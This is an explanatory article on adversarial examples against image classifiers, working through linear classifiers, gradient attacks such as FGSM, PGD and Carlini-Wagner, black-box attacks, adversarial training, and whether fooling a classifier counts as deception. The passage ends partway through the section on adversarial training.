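# Adversarial examples against image classifiers, and whether fooling a classifier is deceiving it

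## What an image classifier computes and what makes an input adversarial

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take an image's pixels and score each label in a fixed list. Two standard examples are a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled "gibbon" after a change too faint to see, and a stop sign with stickers that a classifier labelled "Speed Limit 45".

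The study of adversarial examples belongs partly to computer security, since people rely on learned classifiers to filter email, check faces and read road signs, and partly to research on how such models work. Researchers routinely write that adversarial examples fool or deceive a classifier, but this wording is disputed because it is not obvious that a classifier can be deceived. Whether it can depends partly on how a classifier processes an image, which it does mostly by multiplying and adding numbers.

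### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image 800 pixels wide and 600 high takes 1,440,000 numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses a smaller example with four grey pixels and three labels (cat, dog and ship). For each label, the classifier has one weight per pixel and a constant. It multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant.

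| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 56 | 231 | 24 | 2 | | |
| Cat weights | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog weights | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship weights | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The dog score, for instance, is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. This is the highest score, so the classifier labels the image "dog". (The slide's ship score, 61.95, leaves out the constant.) A deep neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and also ends with one score per label.

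Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax step turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. The scores in the table are so far apart that dog would get a value very close to 1. Li and colleagues illustrate softmax with closer scores, 3.2 for cat, and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other labels. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

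These results are the classifier's confidence in each label. The picture in this example shows a cat, so the classifier has assigned a confidence of 0.87 to a wrong label. Softmax only rescales scores, which does not guarantee that labels with a confidence of 0.87 are right 87 per cent of the time. It rescales them for any input, including a picture that shows nothing on the list of labels.

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector locates and labels each object in a scene. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes detectors as harder to fool, because the attacker has to change the classification in many candidate boxes of different sizes at once. An object that fools a classifier may therefore not fool a detector.

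### The loss and the input gradient

Training uses a measure of how wrong the confidences are, called the loss, which is usually the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the true label. For the cat picture it is −ln 0.13 = 2.04. Full confidence in "cat" would bring it to zero, and ten labels with equal scores would give about 2.3. The training program calculates how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over a large set of labelled images. CIFAR-10, a common practice set, has ten labels and 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even a linear classifier for it has 30,720 weights.

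The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights, so the same calculus gives a slope for every pixel. Together, these slopes form the input gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare training with an attack in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT. Training adjusts the weights θ to make loss(θ, x, y) small, where x is the image and y is its true label. An attack keeps θ fixed and changes the pixels by δ to make loss(θ, x + δ, y) large.

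For a linear classifier with softmax, the slope of the loss at a pixel is the average of the labels' weights for that pixel, with each label counted in proportion to the classifier's confidence in it, minus the true label's weight. If a picture of a dog leaves the four-pixel classifier evenly split between cat and dog, the slopes are −0.65 at the top left, −0.9 at the top right, −1.0 at the bottom left and +1.0 at the bottom right. To raise the loss, an attacker darkens the three pixels with negative slopes and brightens the bottom-right one.

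The same method works on the image in the table, if its true label is dog. Dog's score is 534.7 points higher than cat's. Changing each pixel by one level, in whichever direction favors cat, reduces that lead by 7.1 points. The two left-hand pixels soon reach black and can go no lower, so the attacker needs an allowance of 109 levels per pixel before cat scores higher, at 162.1 to dog's 161.8. No image can make the classifier answer "ship", because dog has a larger weight than ship at every pixel and a larger constant.

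A change of 109 levels out of 255 is large, but the attacker has only four pixels to change. Mądry and colleagues show that, in a linear model, changes of at most ε per pixel can shift a score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if the weights were typically as large as those in the table, changing every number by one level would move the gap between two labels by more than 5,000 points. The direction of the changes matters a great deal, and random noise turns an image into an adversarial example only a small fraction of the time.

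### What counts as adversarial

The perturbation is the change δ that an attacker adds to an input. Experiments usually limit its size. The most common limit, ε (epsilon), caps the change to any one pixel value. Another caps the Euclidean distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The cat attack above has an ε of 109 and a distance of about 166. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, explains that attacks under either limit tend to make slight changes all over the image, whereas a cap on the sum of the absolute changes leads to a few heavily altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper.

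These limits are a poor substitute for "looks the same to a person". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people barely notice when a photograph moves sideways by one pixel, even though the shift is large by any such measure for most images. Li and colleagues show three versions of a portrait, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original.

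Researchers disagree on whether a change to an input must be small to count as adversarial. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* requires small, intentional changes that cause a false prediction. NIST says that the perturbation is often minimal, which allows for larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues find no consistent definition in the literature and adopt a broad one that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

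The broad definition fits real attackers better. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because viewers will tolerate the change and the stream only has to get past the copyright filter. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example.

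Biggio and Roli argue that a realistic attacker uses the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label. They call the assumption that the smallest successful change is best for an attacker the main misconception about these attacks. The four-pixel case supports their argument, since raising the allowance from 109 levels to 110 raises the classifier's confidence in "cat" from 0.57 to 0.98.

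A broad definition also includes images that never showed anything. Mądry and colleagues reproduce patterns that begin as random noise and then take a single step along the gradient towards "airplane". A network trained on CIFAR-10 labels some of them "airplane" with at least 50 per cent confidence. This mistake needs a different description from a mistake on an altered photograph, which has a correct label, usually one that the classifier gave before the change. Noise has no correct label on the list, but softmax still divides a total confidence of one among the labels.

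Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular samples or users.) In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. An attacker who can submit images and read the scores can use them to estimate the gradient, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build an adversarial example on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to be misclassified by another.

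Biggio and Roli doubt that any black-box attacker is wholly ignorant. Anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training images showed animals. Attackers outside the laboratory may also not use gradients at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites that collect passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

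In security terms, all of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

### Evasion before deep networks

Research on evading classifiers predates the panda image. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, studied adversaries who manipulate data so that a classifier misses what it should catch. Spam was the obvious example. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), objected that this work unrealistically assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier.

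In a companion study from the same year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on half a million labelled Hotmail messages. Each filter was a linear classifier much like the one in the table, with words in place of pixels. Their attacker can send test messages but cannot see the weights. The attacker changes an accepted message into a blocked one, word by word, and stops when the filter's label flips, so that the message only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time to find which ones the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. Thirty such words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could not send test messages, and chose words by comparing their frequency in ordinary English and in spam, needed up to 150 words to do the same. Adding random dictionary words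 made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words.

Some researchers hoped that non-linear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded with only 0.025 per cent of the samples. Biggio and Roli recall wondering what an attack designed for non-linear models would do, which led to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov. Their method follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input in small steps, and pulls the sample back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. It evaded support vector machines (a family of classifiers widely used at the time) and neural networks, and it still worked when the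 attacker knew only the type of model and trained a substitute on similar data. The software library *AdversariaLib* (2016) includes a demonstration in which the method changes a handwritten 3 step by step until a linear classifier labels it 7.

### Fooled, misled or deceived

The literature has no settled verb for what an adversarial example does to a classifier. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey by Akhtar and Mian (2018), uses "fool" and defines a "fooling rate" as the percentage of images whose predicted label changes after the perturbation. NIST uses "tricked", "misleads" and "evade", and Molnar uses "deceive" throughout. Mądry and colleagues go further in a caption in their notes, where noise images "fool the model into believing an airplane is present".

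"Fool" and "trick" are readily accepted as figures of speech for causing a wrong output. "Deceive" is more contentious because it traditionally means intentionally causing another to hold a false belief. Gilmer and colleagues apply the word to people, whom camouflage and disguises can deceive, when arguing that adversarial inputs are not unique to machine learning. Opinions differ on whether the word also applies to classifiers. One view is that an attacker does deceive the classifier, because the input serves to mislead a system whose function is to tell things apart. A second view is that nobody can deceive a classifier, because deception requires a false belief and a classifier holds no beliefs. A third view describes the event as an error by the classifier or evasion by the attacker, which leaves open whether the classifier has beliefs.

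## From panda to gibbon: the gradient attack of 2014

The name "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested the assumption that a network good at recognising objects should give a photograph the same label after a tiny change, since such a change cannot turn one kind of object into another. They searched for tiny changes that made the network give a different label.

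### The smallest change that flips a label

Given an image x and a wrong label l, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) looks for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the paper approximates the solution by minimising c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, and adjusting the constant c, which sets how heavily the formula penalises large changes.

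The search worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, for all the networks they studied. One of these was AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with 1,000 labels. They published altered photographs, including one of a school bus, that look unchanged but that AlexNet labels "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 levels.

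They were more surprised that other networks got the same images wrong. To measure how often this happened, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in half and trained small networks on each half. They then altered the test digits until network A mislabelled all of them, and tested two other networks on the altered digits. The last three columns give error rates.

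| Change to the test digits | Average size | A (first half) | B (first half, different layer sizes) | C (second half, same layer sizes as A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that misleads A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool A hardly transfer to C, which misclassified 2.4 per cent of the digits under random noise of about the same size. These changes are only just large enough to flip A's label, and C's label flips at a different point. When the same changes were enlarged by about 60 per cent, C misclassified 43 per cent of the digits. Biggio and Roli's complaint about the fixation on minimal changes applies here too. C had learned from different images, so the shared mistakes suggest that they are not accidents of one training run.

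Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input, and the limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to about 790,000. A limit this large allows adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist or explain why they transfer. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested that adversarial examples might sit in "pockets" of the space of images, so rare that a test set never contains one but so densely spread that one lies near every image, like the rational numbers among the reals.

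*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of such a classifier. It labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and gives rational numbers the opposite label. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number in the test. Tanay and Griffin saw no reason why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

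### Adding up small changes

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to such examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and others had earlier suspected that the networks were too non-linear.

Its argument starts from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every pixel changes by less than the camera or the file can record, the change carries no information about the scene, so the classifier's label should stay the same. If the label does change, that counts as a mistake regardless of what anyone sees in the picture.

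The attack on the four-pixel classifier carries over to any linear score w·x, where w holds the weights. The perturbation η that raises the score most moves each input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

η = ε·sign(w)

With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by w·η = ε·m·n.

Suppose the image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 inputs, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. With ε = 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. It is then 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03.

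If the score is one label's lead over another, then after softmax a shift of 10.5 changes the ratio of their confidences by a factor of 36,000, while a shift of 0.03 changes it by 3 per cent. This would explain why classifiers can withstand heavy noise but fail under small adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51 per cent correctly. It labelled none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

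A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have an input gradient. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss, with weights θ and true label y. Close to the image,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The right-hand side is linear in η, with the gradient in the place of w, so the same reasoning gives the perturbation that raises it most:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker runs the network once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient, keeps only its signs, and adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value. A pixel with a tiny slope therefore changes as much as one with a steep slope. The attack is untargeted because it raises the loss for the true label without choosing a wrong one. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, the method gives the most damaging perturbation within the limit. For a deep network it is an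 approximation, and the label may not change. The method takes far less computation than the L-BFGS search, so researchers can make new adversarial examples throughout training.

### The panda and the digits

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google. It labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They computed the signs of the gradient, multiplied them by 0.007 and added them to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The pattern of signs alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" (a roundworm) with 8.2 per cent confidence.

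The network classified neither the photograph nor the perturbation as a gibbon on its own. The perturbation used the signs of the gradient at that particular photograph, and it had its effect when added to that photograph.

To measure error rates, Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used the MNIST digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on the original digits and 99 per cent on the altered ones. A linear softmax classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9 per cent under attack, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each pass on the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a related network had an error rate of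 87.15 per cent at ε = 0.1.

The change to the digits is easy to see. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, enough to turn white paper a definite grey. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because each pixel of a digit in effect records "ink" or "no ink", and people still read the altered digits easily. That is a fair reason to call the wrong labels mistakes. But because the change is visible, the high error rates on digits are a separate finding from the invisible change to the panda.

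Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that a model can label its test images correctly without understanding the task. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks convincing from the expected viewpoint. In this comparison, the classifier is the false front, and the people who trust its test score are deceived. When Goodfellow wrote for a general audience, he instead described an adversarial example as making a classifier "believe" that the image belongs to the wrong class.

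### A change too small for the file

That remark comes from *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on the website KDnuggets. Goodfellow also explains there that he and his colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network by too little to alter the 8-bit image used for publication, a detail that most retellings of the panda leave out. By his account, the "panda" and "gibbon" images in the figure are identical pixel for pixel.

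The original caption differs from the later account. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote there that 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. A change of one whole bit, say from level 120 to 121, would survive in the file. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Goodfellow, agreed with the later account in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They wrote that the perturbation was smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it.

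The value 0.007 nearly reconciles these statements. If GoogLeNet's inputs ran from −1 to 1, one level would be 2/255, or 0.0078, and 0.007 would be about nine-tenths of a level. (On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be almost two levels.) But if the software rounded to the nearest whole level, nine-tenths would become one, and the saved image would have changed. Whether it did depends on how the software converted the numbers, which none of the three accounts describes.

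An ordinary digital photograph stores whole-number brightness levels, so an attacker who can only put things in front of a lens cannot deliver a value between two levels. The panda experiment needed direct access to the network's numerical input. It is therefore good evidence about the function GoogLeNet computes, but weak evidence about what an attacker could do to a system that gets its images from a camera.

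Slightly larger changes can fool a classifier even when pixel values are whole numbers. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the fast method to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The smallest change they tried, ε = 2, halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They also printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light and cropped the photos automatically. The classifier still got a large fraction wrong. They had not designed the perturbations to survive printing and photography, but they allowed changes of up to 16 levels, several times the size of the change to the panda.

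Rounding matters most to attackers who want the smallest possible change. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding can make the original classifier label the image correctly again, which casts doubt on comparisons of minimal perturbations. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), noted that earlier work had largely ignored the problem. Their own attack rounds the pixels at the end and, if that makes the attack fail, changes one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed. A later method, *DMS* (2024), uses the gradient to choose how to round each value. An 8-bit file therefore rules out the panda's exact perturbation but still allows many others.

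### Are deep networks too linear?

The fast method's success may have causes other than the linearity that inspired it, but Goodfellow and colleagues offered further evidence for the linear explanation. They moved a handwritten 4 along the attack direction and plotted a maxout network's ten scores. The lines were straight apart from occasional bends, and the wrong labels held over long stretches, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Using a stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner later found that the target label's score also rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of two collections.

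The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If the direction of a perturbation is what matters, it will mislead any network whose gradient points roughly the same way, and networks that learn the same task may well have similar gradients. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the digits that had misled the maxout network to a linear softmax classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. An RBF network, whose confidence in a label fades with distance from a stored pattern, agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3 per cent of such cases. When attacked itself, the RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that transfer.

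Tanay and Griffin disputed this explanation. They accepted that the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, but pointed out that the score grows too, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by more than fifty, and trained a linear classifier on each version to separate 3s from 7s. The perturbations that fooled the two classifiers looked equally strong.

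This objection is right for enlarged digits, but whether it holds for ordinary images depends on how closely they align with the weights. In the earlier example of 150,528 inputs with weights of size 0.01, suppose the pixel values have a typical size of 0.5. If every pixel value had the same sign as its weight, the score would be about 753, and a shift of 10.5 would barely change it. If the signs were unrelated, the score would typically be about 2, much smaller than the shift. Enlarging a digit preserves the alignment because it fills the image with near-copies of existing pixels, but a photograph with more real detail may not have the same alignment.

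The second case provably applies to networks with random weights. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) considered networks of fixed depth that replace negative values with zero between layers. They showed that, with high probability, a single step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output, even when the ratio of the step's length to the input's is only on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. This happens because the networks are very close to linear around any given input. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any width and many other non-linear steps. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. Both results concern untrained networks, however, and Bartlett and colleagues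 leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images have noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. After training, the classifier ignores the left half and weighs every pixel on the right equally. To change the label of a black image, an attacker has to lighten the right half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change the label too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Here the images line up almost perfectly with the weights, so small changes to the pixels cannot add up to enough to change the label.

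Tanay and Griffin object that the perturbations to the digits are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had called the pattern unrecognisable. If Tanay and Griffin are right, the logistic regression result is weak evidence about GoogLeNet, where the perturbation is invisible in the image and looks like static when shown by itself.

Their alternative starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary must cross the sheet in the right place, but it can tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet. It then still separates the test images, but a small change can move any image to the wrong side. They measured the tilt for 3s and 7s as an angle from the simplest boundary, which lies halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees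 with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, and about 83 degrees with very weak regularisation. At 83 degrees, the classifier had overfitted its training images and its weights looked like noise.

Andrej Karpathy, in the blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, describes the same pattern in a linear classifier for ImageNet photographs. Strong regularisation gave smooth weights, 1.6 per cent accuracy and perturbations that people could notice. Weak regularisation gave 2.8 per cent accuracy, and perturbations that were practically invisible produced 100 per cent confidence in wrong labels. (With 1,000 labels, guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.)

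The tilted boundary better explains why only some linear classifiers are vulnerable, but its diagnosis of overfitting is less convincing for deep networks. Goodfellow reports that he and his colleagues tried weight penalties and several other standard forms of regularisation, and none solved the problem. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on separate halves of the digits. Montanari and Wu point out that approximate linearity is compatible with a later explanation, that networks rely on fragile patterns that do predict the label.

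Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. They expected an image and its fast-gradient counterpart to share a region if the linear explanation were true, but the line between them crossed many regions. For ordinarily trained networks on one image collection, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction, though for about a quarter of the lines it crossed no more.

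The gradient may change little from one region to the next, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, which counts against the claim that vulnerable networks are the ones that are too linear.

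These results rule out the idea that a network is linear in every direction around an image. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the score climbs fairly steadily in the attack direction, because the gradient's other components can change a lot while the slope along that direction stays about the same. Carlini and Wagner's correlations support the more modest claim, although their attack searches for its direction, while the fast method uses the first one it computes.

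The results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest where the linear approximation stops holding. In a linear model, a step sixteen times as long shifts the score sixteen times as far, but when they raised ε from 2 to 32, the accuracy of Inception v3 under the fast method stayed about the same. Recomputing the gradient along the way also gains nothing in a linear model with two labels, because the gradient's signs never change. But for Inception v3, many small steps with a fresh gradient each time lowered accuracy more than one large step did, as long as ε stayed below 48.

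## Stronger attacks, defences and how today's models hold up

Taking many small steps with a fresh gradient each time, as Kurakin and colleagues did, has since become the standard way to attack a network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the highest loss within a fixed limit. Their search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration takes a small fast-gradient-sign step of size α, then moves the result back inside the limit:

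xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

L is the loss, and Π clips every pixel value to within ε of the original image. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss. The search usually starts from a random point within this range, so an attacker whose first run fails can try again from another point.

Suppose an image has two pixels, whose brightness changes by a and b levels, and the loss rises by 4a + b − 0.5ab. In this invented formula, each pixel's slope depends on the other pixel. Let ε be 8 and α be 5, with the attack starting from the original image.

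| Iteration | Change so far (a, b) | Slopes (4 − 0.5b, 1 − 0.5a) | After the step | After clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 12.5 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | (1.5, −1.5) | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 32 |

A single step of 8 levels along the original gradient would end at (8, 8) and raise the loss by only 8. PGD does better because the second pixel's slope has changed sign by the second iteration, so the attack starts moving that pixel the other way. Two more iterations take it to (8, −8), where the loss is up by 56, the most the limit allows.

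The loss of a real network has many peaks, and a gradient search can get stuck on a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but at very similar losses. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better than PGD, though they accept isolated higher peaks may exist. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In a linear model such a change would lower the loss, but here it raised it, which is further evidence that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate away from the image.

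### The smallest change for a chosen label

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* fixes a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it. For Euclidean distance, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score for label i, before softmax. The first term penalises large changes. f is how far label t's score falls below the highest score among the other labels. In the earlier softmax example, where "cat" scored 3.2 and the leading label 5.1, f would start at 1.9 for an attack aimed at "cat".

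The constant κ sets how far the target label's score must lead the others. If κ is 0, f stops improving once "cat" ties for the highest score. If κ is 2, f keeps improving until "cat" leads by two points, which is a confidence of 0.88 when there are only two labels. The constant c sets how much success counts relative to distortion. If c is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the search makes bigger changes than necessary, so the attack tries a series of values and keeps the smallest one that works. The attack also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which keeps the pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping.

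Szegedy and colleagues had used the same approach with the ordinary loss in place of f. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, the ordinary loss did worst, a factor of three worse in quality than the best. They attribute this to the slope of objectives based on softmax, which can be about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the adversarial one, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Raw scores change at a much steadier rate.

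In one extreme case, their attack made Inception v3 mislabel ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change that an ordinary image file can store.

### Attacks without the model's gradient

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a substitute on the labels the model returns and rely on transfer. Success depends on how similar the two models are. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack, using seven-step PGD with a limit of 8 levels out of 255. The network labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

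| Network used to make the adversarial examples | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| A copy trained the same way from another random start | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Examples from the ordinary copy barely affected the defended network, so an attacker would need a substitute trained in a similar way. A larger κ can also help, because an example that crosses the substitute's boundary by a wide margin is more likely to cross the target's. The enlarged perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues likewise transferred better than minimal ones.

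The other approach estimates the gradient from repeated queries. The direct way is to raise and lower one pixel value at a time and record how the loss changes. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image and more than 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) instead changes every pixel value at once, raising some and lowering others at random.

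The two-pixel image shows why this works. Brightening both pixels by one level raises the loss by 4.5, and darkening both lowers it by 5.5, so the slope along that pattern is half the difference, or 5. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second raises the loss by 3.5, and the reverse lowers it by 2.5, so the slope is 3. Multiplying each pattern by its slope gives (5, 5) and (3, −3), and their average is (4, 1), the exact gradient. With thousands of pixels, an attacker tries far fewer patterns than there are pixels and gets only a rough estimate. That can be enough, because a sign step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and can still raise the loss when some of them are wrong.

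Some attacks don't even estimate the gradient. Sparse-RS changes a few pixels at random and keeps the change if it helps the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that this takes many queries in cases where the gradient could guide the search. On ImageNet, with a limit of 50 changed pixels, Sparse-RS trailed a gradient-based attack by 9.8 points on one network. But it still works when a network's gradient is useless, which makes it valuable for testing defences.

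### Training on the attacks

The most successful defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on the loss for each original digit and the loss for its fast-gradient version. They recomputed the fast-gradient versions throughout training as the weights changed. The error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and the error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate under attack at 86.2 per cent, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes to the pixels.

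The newly trained network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4 per cent on average. The 17.9 per cent is open to some doubt, because adversarial examples made on the original network gave the new one a higher error rate, 19.6 per cent, than examples made with its own gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so the single-step attack evidently missed some of the most damaging changes.

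Mądry and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem. When they trained with the one-step attack at large limits, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. They therefore trained against the strongest attack they had, and wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y)]

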